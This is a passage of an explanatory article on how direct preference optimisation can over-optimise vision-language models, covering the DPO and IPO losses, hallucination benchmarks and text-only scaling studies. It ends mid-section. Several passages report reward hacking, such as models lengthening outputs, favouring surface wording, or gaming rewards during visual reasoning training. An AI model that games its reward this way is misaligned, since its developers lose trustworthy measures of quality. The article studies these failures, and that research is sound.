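# Over-optimisation of direct preference objectives in vision-language models

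## How preference pairs train a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Late in its training, developers often use preference pairs, which are two responses to the same image and question, with one marked as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). The older method fits a reward model, a second network that scores responses, to these pairs and then trains the VLM to produce responses that score highly. A direct preference objective omits the reward model and computes the training loss on the pairs themselves. The best-known one is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced for text-only models.

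Preference training for VLMs usually aims to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. During this training, the loss can keep falling while the model's descriptions become no more accurate, or get worse. Over-optimisation means training past the point where true quality starts to fall, even though the measured objective is still improving. Understanding how this happens in a VLM requires knowing the loss, the preference pairs used to compute it and the benchmarks researchers use to judge the trained model.

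### From an image to a sentence

A typical VLM has three parts, as Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe it: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors of numbers, a language model, and a network that brings the two into line. The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the answer so far. A sampling rule picks one token, adds it to the answer, and the step repeats. The log-probability of a whole response is therefore a sum over its tokens:

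$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the image and question together, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before $y_t$, and $\pi$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

For a photograph of a red bus, "A red bus is at the stop" is correct and "A blue bus is at the stop" is a hallucination, even though only one word, the colour, is wrong. Such an error can come from misreading the image or from the language prior, which is what the model expects from text alone. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found signs that the language prior contributed to errors in earlier captioning models. The models that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that a text-only language model would also have predicted.

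### Rewards, preferences and the KL penalty

Suppose that every response has a reward $r(x, y)$, a number for how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

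The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the red-bus and blue-bus sentences had equal rewards, people would choose each half the time. If the red-bus sentence's reward were higher by 2, they would choose it about 88 percent of the time. These percentages depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them.

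In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to labelled pairs by this formula. Then they train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

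The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which extended the method to VLMs, presents the penalty as a guard against reward hacking, which is raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve the intended goal.

### The DPO loss

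DPO starts from the same penalised objective and solves it on paper. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each image and question, of the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)$$

Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

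The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model under the penalty. Its probabilities are those of the reference model, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and then rescaled. Increasing $\beta$ weakens this reweighting and keeps $\pi^*$ closer to the reference model.

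This solution is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses of a pair answer the same image and question, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a preference probability made only of model probabilities. The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ by the trainable $\pi_\theta$ and to maximise the likelihood of the labels in the data. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

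$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs. Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ is an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$: positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, negative if less. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. DPO lowers its loss by widening the margin.

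In an invented example for the bus, the reference model gives "red" a probability of 0.5 and "blue" 0.4 where the two sentences first differ. Training moves these to 0.7 and 0.2 and leaves all other token probabilities unchanged. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin rises from 0 to $0.1 \times (\log 1.4 - \log 0.5) \approx 0.10$, and the loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to about 0.643. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it does not fix the level of either probability.

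DPO's appeal is largely practical. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two. They also report that, because DPO has no separate reward model to smooth over noisy labels, it is more sensitive than RLHF to errors in the preference pairs and performs worse on prompts unlike those in the training data.

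### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which its value rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with equal weight. Both pushes act on the same parameters, so they can interfere with each other. In the bus sentences, both responses begin with "A" in the same context, so its two contributions cancel exactly. The contributions of "red" and "blue" remain, as do those of the later words, because they follow different colours.

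The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ determines how strongly each pair changes the model. It starts at one half because both implicit rewards are zero before training. During training, it is above one half for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. For correctly ranked pairs, it falls towards zero as the margin widens but never reaches it, so these pairs still have some effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this factor could make a language model degenerate.

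### Where the pairs come from

In the original recipe, the reference model generates both responses and people label them. This would give on-policy data, meaning responses that the model being trained produced or would readily produce. Many developers instead reuse public datasets, which often contain other models' text. *MM-RLHF* (2025), for instance, includes responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B. When the model that produced the data is not available, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, to bring it closer to that model.

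Human ranking is the oldest method. The VLM describes the photograph twice, once as "A red bus waits at the stop" and once as "There is a blue bus beside the road", and an annotator picks the first. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for about $3,000. They told workers to prefer the response with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only when neither response had any. Annotators often cannot agree on which of two long descriptions is better overall, because each may have its own merits and mistakes.

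Because of that difficulty, *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses human corrections. If the model writes "A blue bus is at the stop" and the bus is red, an annotator changes "blue" to "red". The corrected sentence becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

An AI judge can either choose between descriptions or correct them. To choose, a second model looks at the photograph and both sentences and picks the one about the red bus. For correction, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, gave GPT-4 the VLM's description and the human annotations of the image, and GPT-4 looked for hallucinations and wrote a version without them. A judge that works from annotations can't check details they omit. If no annotator recorded the colour of the bus, for example, GPT-4 has no basis for correcting "blue".

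A developer can also make the rejected response by injecting an error into a correct description. For example, a program or a language model can replace "red" with "blue" in "A red bus is at the stop". This takes little work, and the developer knows exactly what differs between the two texts, but the VLM may rarely make such an error itself.

Developers can use degraded images to get rejected responses from the VLM's own mistakes. The developer blurs the photograph until the colour is hard to see and asks the VLM for a description. If it answers "A blue bus is at the stop", that sentence becomes the rejected response for the clear photograph. Another variant keeps the text fixed as "A red bus is at the stop" and treats the clear image as a better match for it than the blurred one. In this variant the image differs within the pair, so $Z(x)$ no longer cancels and the derivation above does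 not cover the adapted DPO loss.

### How researchers count hallucinations

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues, checks the objects in a free description against those known to be in the image. It has two forms:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

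The measure covers only the 80 object types labelled in COCO, a public image collection, and uses a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" to "person". It does not count invented objects outside those types, or errors in colour, number or position. For an image of a bus, the caption "a blue bus" therefore scores perfectly whatever colour the bus is.

CHAIR scores also depend heavily on how much a model writes. Li and colleagues ran the same models with two similar instructions, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent for LLaVA, and from 25.4 to 76.8 percent for mPLUG-Owl, whose captions became nearly three times as long. InstructBLIP had the lowest rate under both instructions and also wrote the shortest captions. CHAIR results are therefore comparable only under the same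 prompt and length limit. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, so its scores can't be compared directly with those for Li and colleagues' short captions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions, so that a model can't look better merely by leaving objects out.

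Object HalBench applies the same idea to long descriptions. In Yu and colleagues' version, a VLM describes 300 COCO images under eight different prompts, and ChatGPT lists the objects in each answer. The response-level rate is the number of responses with a hallucinated object divided by the number that mention any COCO object. The mention-level rate is the number of false object mentions divided by all object mentions. A long answer has more chances to include a hallucinated object and so count towards the response-level rate, but many correct mentions can keep its mention-level rate low. Four of the eight prompts explicitly ask for colours, but ChatGPT is instructed to leave out colour and other properties when it extracts objects, so the blue bus isn't counted as an error here either.

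This blind spot is large, since objects made up only 41.2 percent of the segments that annotators corrected for RLHF-V. The rest were errors of position, number, attribute, action and other kinds. On Object HalBench, the RLHF-V model had a response-level hallucination rate of 12.2 percent, slightly lower than GPT-4V's 13.6 percent. But when people marked hallucinations of every kind on a separate set of 146 samples, they found them in 55.5 percent of RLHF-V's responses and 45.9 percent of GPT-4V's.

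POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), designed by Li and colleagues, replaces free description with yes/no questions of the form "Is there a bus in the image?" Half the questions are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, because they are common in the dataset (popular), or because they often appear alongside what is in the picture (adversarial), such as a car next to a bus. The full test has 27,000 questions on images from three datasets, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses it. Caption length no longer matters. *H-POPE* (2024) also stresses this advantage but calls the test coarse-grained. POPE has no questions on colour, number or position. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall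 on the "yes" answers, can also mislead. MultiModal-GPT reached an F1 of 66.68 on the random questions with an accuracy of 50.03 percent, about what a model gets by always answering "yes". Sun and colleagues add that a VLM's yes/no answers sometimes disagree with its own detailed description of the same image.

AMBER covers both formats. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, annotated 1,004 images by hand. For free descriptions the benchmark has four scores:

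- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image.
- Cover, the share of annotated objects that the response mentions.
- Hal, the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object.
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that come from a list of tempting but absent ones.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that AMBER computes CHAIR for each response and then averages the scores, whereas the original metric pools all mentions. For example, if one response has one false object out of two and another has none out of eight, AMBER's method gives 25 percent and the original gives 10 percent.

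The yes/no part of AMBER includes attributes and relations, and a question such as "Is the bus blue in this image?" would expose the error. But the free-description scores count only objects, and they skip any object missing from all of AMBER's annotation lists. The combined AMBER Score averages the yes/no F1 with one minus CHAIR and leaves out Cover, so a VLM can improve its score by mentioning less.

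Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench from 96 open questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. The questions are of eight types, including object attributes, counting and spatial relations. GPT-4 grades the answers using object names and a human-written reference answer, without seeing the images. Wrongly calling a bus blue would lower the model's score if the question asked about the bus's colour, but the error might go unnoticed if the reference answer did not mention the colour. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human judgement in 94 percent of cases for two models. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable at detecting hallucinations because the text annotations are incomplete, so they had people do that part. With only 96 questions, a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. Sun and colleagues concede that short or evasive answers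 can score well, and they recommend running a general test of helpfulness alongside MMHal-Bench.

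## Why a direct preference objective can be over-optimised

Over-optimisation in RLHF happens because the language model learns to write text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. DPO has no reward model to exploit, yet quality can still rise and then fall during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed this for text-only models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* and called it puzzling. Most of the theory and the best measurements concern text-only models, and it is uncertain how far they apply to VLMs.

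### The proxy and the goal

The goal of preference training is a model that writes good responses to images it has not seen before. If $r^*(x,y)$ is the true quality of a response, the goal is to maximise

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]$$

For a VLM, $r^*$ would depend on whether a description is accurate and whether it covers what matters in the image. Nobody can compute it directly, so DPO optimises a proxy, the margin on a finite set of labelled pairs, and some of those labels are wrong. The responses also differ, because those in the formula above come from the trained model, while the DPO loss uses only responses from the dataset. Training can widen the margin between "A red bus is at the stop" and "A blue bus is at the stop", but when a user asks for a description, the VLM may write a third sentence that annotators never compared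 with another.

Ordinary overfitting occurs when the loss keeps falling on the training pairs but rises on new pairs of the same kind. A developer can detect it by holding some pairs out of training. Over-optimisation is a gap between the objective and true quality, and it can occur while the loss on held-out pairs is still falling. Reward hacking describes how a model raises its reward. Suppose the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer. A model that learns to favour length will widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs too. It has not overfitted, but it is hacking the reward, and over-optimisation begins once its descriptions get worse.

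Usage in the literature is looser. Rafailov and colleagues treat overfitting in supervised learning and reward hacking as two forms of over-optimisation. Papers on VLMs often use "overfitting" and "over-optimisation" interchangeably. For example, *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes both "overfitting" and "over-optimization" on easy pairs. Its training curves show the implicit reward on held-out pairs but no measure of true quality.

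### A margin without a limit

One cause of over-optimisation is the shape of the DPO loss, which is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for a pair with margin $m$. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it never reaches zero. Disagreement between annotators can limit the margin. If one person in five prefers the other response and the data reflect this, the average loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. If the same response is always preferred, widening the margin always lowers the loss.

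Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out what this does to the KL penalty. The best model under the penalty satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))/\beta}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, a response can win with probability 1 only if its reward is infinitely higher than the other's. The rejected response then ends up with probability zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. A large $\beta$ is meant to keep the model close to the reference model, but here it has no effect on the final solution, although it does affect a training run of limited length. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 5 requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of $e^{50}$, while at $\beta = 1$ the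 factor is only $e^5$. A higher $\beta$ therefore means the model moves less for the same margin, but it doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move.

Small datasets make preferences look more one-sided than they are. If 80 percent of people would prefer a response, three annotators will all pick it about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), and the preference will look unanimous. With a single label per pair, it always looks unanimous. When two responses differ on a visible fact, the labels are nearly unanimous even with many annotators, because almost everyone who sees a photograph of a red bus will reject a response that calls the bus blue.

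According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF is less prone to over-optimisation in practice because its reward model tends to underfit. Developers regularise the reward model, its rewards stay finite, and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model, though developers can still stop training early.

Their own remedy changes the objective. They define a family of objectives of the form

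$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $p^*$ is the probability that people prefer the model's response $y$ to a comparison response $y'$, $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases, and $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, which goes to infinity as $q$ approaches 1. Under this function, raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.996 earns as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.73. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead. Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, the penalty keeps its weight however one-sided the preferences are.

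For a dataset of pairs, this choice leads to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right], \qquad h_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The quantity $h_\theta$ is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$, and IPO gives it a finite target of $1/(2\tau)$. If the margin exceeds the target, the loss rises again and training reduces the margin. In the bus example, the reference model gave "red" a probability of 0.5 and "blue" 0.4, so the odds were 1.25 to 1. With $\tau = 1$, the target is 0.5 and the odds should rise to about 2 to 1, while with $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5 and they should rise to about 185 to 1.

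Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also compared DPO and IPO on toy problems without text. In one, a model chose among three options, and the data contained three comparisons that ranked them consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to the top option at every value of $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when $\tau$ was large. DPO also pushes the probability of an option that never wins to zero. They expect this to be the more common problem in real data, since most possible responses appear rarely or never and so have little chance to win a comparison.

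IPO's target is relative to the reference model, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can reach zero IPO loss and still be in the wrong order. For example, if a VLM's language prior strongly favours blue buses, the reference model might give "blue" ten times the probability of the preferred answer, "red". At $\tau = 1$, IPO's target is a relative shift of only $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ towards "red", which leaves "blue" about six times as likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, limits only the ratio between the two responses, so both probabilities could still fall far below their starting values.

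There is little sign so far that the finite target helps VLMs. *CLIP-DPO* (2024) compared several losses on the same kind of preference data. DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ had an AMBER Score of 85.3, against 83.6 for IPO and 83.3 for DPO at $\beta = 0.3$. IPO was slightly ahead of both DPO settings on general benchmarks (64.5, against 63.8 and 64.0). The comparison has one score for each loss and no measurements during training, so we can't tell whether any run had passed its peak.

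### Quality against distance from the reference model

The standard way to look for a peak comes from RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to plot true reward against distance from the initial model, but human labels for so many measurements were too expensive. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and language models then trained against the smaller ones. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

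$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For positive $b$ the curve rises until $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping, in that it halted the model sooner but did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, though the result may be sensitive to training settings.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same curve without a reward model. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model to summarise Reddit posts from example summaries, then trained it for one epoch (one pass through the data) on 92,000 pairs of summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), whose loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, stops pushing a pair apart once the margin $m$ reaches 1. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and model size. A small $\beta$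 gives a wide KL budget, so the model can end up far from the reference model.

To judge true quality, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries, in random order. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's summary. They measured it at four points during each run and again at the end of training.

For all three losses, the win rate rose, peaked and then fell as the KL budget widened. With wide budgets, most runs did best after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. At that point the model had not yet seen most of the pairs, so repeated training on the same examples cannot explain the decline.

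The 1B model moved much further from the reference model than larger models did under the same settings, and it began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9B model over-optimised less, and with IPO it did so little or not at all. Across sizes, IPO generally ended closer to the reference model than the other losses at the same $\beta$ and seemed to over-optimise less, as expected from the unbounded-margin argument. SLiC fits that argument less well, because it behaved much like DPO even though its loss also stops rewarding a wider margin once the margin reaches 1. Unlike IPO, SLiC does not penalise a margin for being too wide, which may explain part of the difference.

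A second text-only study casts some doubt on IPO's advantage. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) trained much smaller summarisation models (110 million parameters) and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. Every loss gave its best results at the same KL divergence, but at a different $\beta$. If this holds more widely, IPO does better at a given $\beta$ mainly because it keeps the model closer to its starting point, which a developer could also achieve by choosing a different $\beta$ for DPO.

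Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted the new curves when win rate replaced gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the peak. A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a single dip could be noise, but the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar trade-off for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma2-2b, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 Turbo's judgements are only a stand-in for human ones.

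For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly correlated much with the win rate. For IPO, ranking accuracy correlated weakly with win rate, but only because larger models did better on both, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. The distinction between over-optimisation and overfitting matters in practice because a developer who monitors the loss on held-out pairs can miss the point at which quality starts to fall.

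DPO models tend to take the shortcut of writing longer and longer summaries, so Rafailov and colleagues added a penalty on length. The model still over-optimised, possibly more than before. *AlphaDPO* (2024), which adapts the target margin to each preference pair, reports a milder decline as KL divergence grows. Both studies used text-only models.

### Responses that the data barely cover

If a bounded loss doesn't always prevent the decline, something else must contribute. Rafailov and colleagues point to how little the preference pairs constrain the model. The loss depends only on differences between compared responses, which are a tiny fraction of what a model could write.

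In a simple example, a photograph has three possible descriptions, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, to which the reference model gives equal probability. One annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and nobody judges $y_3$. The DPO loss is lowest when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally likely, so a model with probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 has the same loss as one with 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The second model would nearly always write the description that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the data, the loss has infinitely many optimal solutions that give probability to responses outside the data.

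Such solutions could exist without training ever reaching them, so the researchers also ran a small experiment. A recurrent network, a simple kind of sequence model, learned to choose paths through a tree of possible actions. It first imitated three example paths and then trained on a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a good deal of probability moved to paths outside the preference data. The two compared paths could lose much of their probability. This is a small-scale form of likelihood displacement, in which the probability of chosen responses falls while the loss also falls. The DPO runs were noisy, and the experiment deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data by using only one preference.

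Responses that do appear in the data, but only once or twice, cause a different problem. Preference labels are partly random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose true reward is lower by 1 still wins about 27 percent of comparisons. Over many comparisons such upsets average out, but a rare response may get only one. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two results:

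- Type I reward hacking: a poor response with few comparisons wins by luck, and training makes it much more probable.
- Type II reward hacking: a good response with few comparisons loses by luck, and training suppresses it, so that the model gets worse than it was at the start.

In an image version of Type II, a VLM might correctly describe a bus as "turquoise", a word that occurs in only one pair in the dataset, and an annotator who sees the bus as blue might reject the description. The model then learns to avoid a correct word. In a Type I case, a rare and wrong colour word would win its only comparison and become more likely.

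Rashidinejad and Tian prove that both can happen in problems with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. In their Type I result, more than half of the data covers the best response, but one comparison involving a poor response is enough to cause the failure. With a probability of at least about 10 percent, the trained model's average reward is more than 0.15 below the best available. This holds for DPO and IPO at any penalty strength. In their Type II result, the reference model is already the best one available, and training lowers its average reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least about 10 percent. This holds for DPO at any $\beta$ and for IPO at any $\tau$ up to 1. Adding a term that raises the probability of chosen responses does not prevent DPO's failure here.

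Their models cannot produce an infinite margin, because the proofs keep every parameter between 0 and 1. The failure is therefore separate from the one IPO addresses, which is why both results include IPO.

A small distance from the reference model does not exclude either type, because KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, not how well the data cover each response. If the reference model gives three responses a third each, the most lopsided model that the proofs allow gives one of them 58 percent and the others 21 percent each. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.12, whether the favoured response is the best or the worst. The penalty also compares the trained model with the reference model, but the reliability of a label depends on how often the dataset includes the response, and that dataset may come from other models entirely. A much stronger penalty would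 limit the damage by preventing the model from learning much, even from pairs with reliable labels.

Rashidinejad and Tian reduce the influence of poorly covered responses and adjust labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs gradually lose their effect, rather than penalising all movement. Their method scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following for text-only models. The proofs show what can go wrong in small, purpose-built problems, but not how often it happens in a preference dataset of ordinary size, with or without images.

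### The missing curve for vision-language models

To repeat the text-only experiment with images, researchers would save a VLM at several points during DPO training, measure each version's KL divergence from the reference model, and have people check its descriptions for omissions and errors of every kind. Literature searches up to October 2026 found no study that plots true quality against KL divergence or training steps for a VLM under DPO, although several come close.

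The closest test of over-optimisation is by Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), who varied the number of preference pairs in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*. With more pairs, hallucination kept falling, but so did F1 and coverage of the objects in the image. Their main results also show the loss of coverage. After training on 5,200 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of AMBER responses with a hallucinated object fell from 32.5 to 12.6 percent, and its coverage fell from 50.5 to 40.8 percent. They call the pattern over-optimisation, and it fits the definition, since a measured score improves while part of true quality declines. However, a larger dataset usually means both more information and more training steps, so the result can't show which caused the decline or where overall quality would peak.

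Other studies vary the penalty or measure the distance, but do not combine the two. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which sets several negative images against the original image during training, found the best quality and hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench at $\beta$ between 0.45 and 0.75. A best value in the middle of the range is consistent with a hump-shaped curve, but MMHal-Bench is small, and different values of $\beta$ are not the same as points along one run. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) measured KL divergence on 200 responses that GPT-4V had revised and found that DPO changed it very little, but did not relate the divergence to quality.

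*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) shows no clear decline in a 2-billion-parameter VLM after two epochs of DPO on its own responses. Question-answering scores moved by at most 1.8 points in either direction. The share of hallucinated object mentions fell from 8.3 to 7.3 percent with verified pairs and to 8.2 percent with random pairs. This is only weak evidence that VLMs are immune to over-optimisation. The runs used between about 2,000 and 3,500 pairs, so two epochs amount to at most about 7,000 pair presentations, whereas the text-only models of Rafailov and colleagues typically peaked after about 23,000. Training may have stopped too early to show a decline, though differences in learning rate and data make the two counts only roughly comparable.

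VLMs over-optimise when the reward is explicit. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when models of 2 to 32 billion parameters were trained on visual questions, reward could rise while visual reasoning got worse. With rewards that checked only the final outcome, the rate of reward hacking reached 48.1 percent. The rate was even higher among examples whose reward had increased during training, which suggests that training created new failures beyond those the model already had. Larger models hacked the reward less, as in the text-only DPO experiments, but size alone did not prevent reward hacking.

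## The view that models learn wording instead of fact

The DPO loss does not measure truth. Any difference between chosen and rejected responses can widen the margin if it recurs across the dataset, and a false detail may be only a small part of what separates the two texts. On one view, preference training can fail to make VLMs more truthful because the models learn surface differences in length, style, vocabulary or source that have no bearing on truth.

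The case for this view is strongest for long descriptions. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so small changes to many words can outweigh a large change to one. In the earlier bus example, shifting probability from "blue" to "red" added about 0.10 to the margin at $\beta = 0.1$. If the two descriptions also differ in 40 words of style, and training shifts the log-probability of each by only 0.05 in the favourable direction, the margin grows by another $0.1 \times 40 \times 0.05 = 0.20$, twice as much, without the model getting any better at recognising colours.

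### Preferred behaviour, shallow bias and random variation

In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues write the difference between a preferred and an inferior response as a sum:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

- $Y_p$ is the truly preferred behaviour, such as being trustworthy and helpful.
- $Y_s$ is a shallow bias that correlates with the labels but has nothing to do with human judgement, such as a particular word that appears more often in chosen responses.
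- $Y_n$ is random linguistic variation, meaning different ways of saying the same thing.

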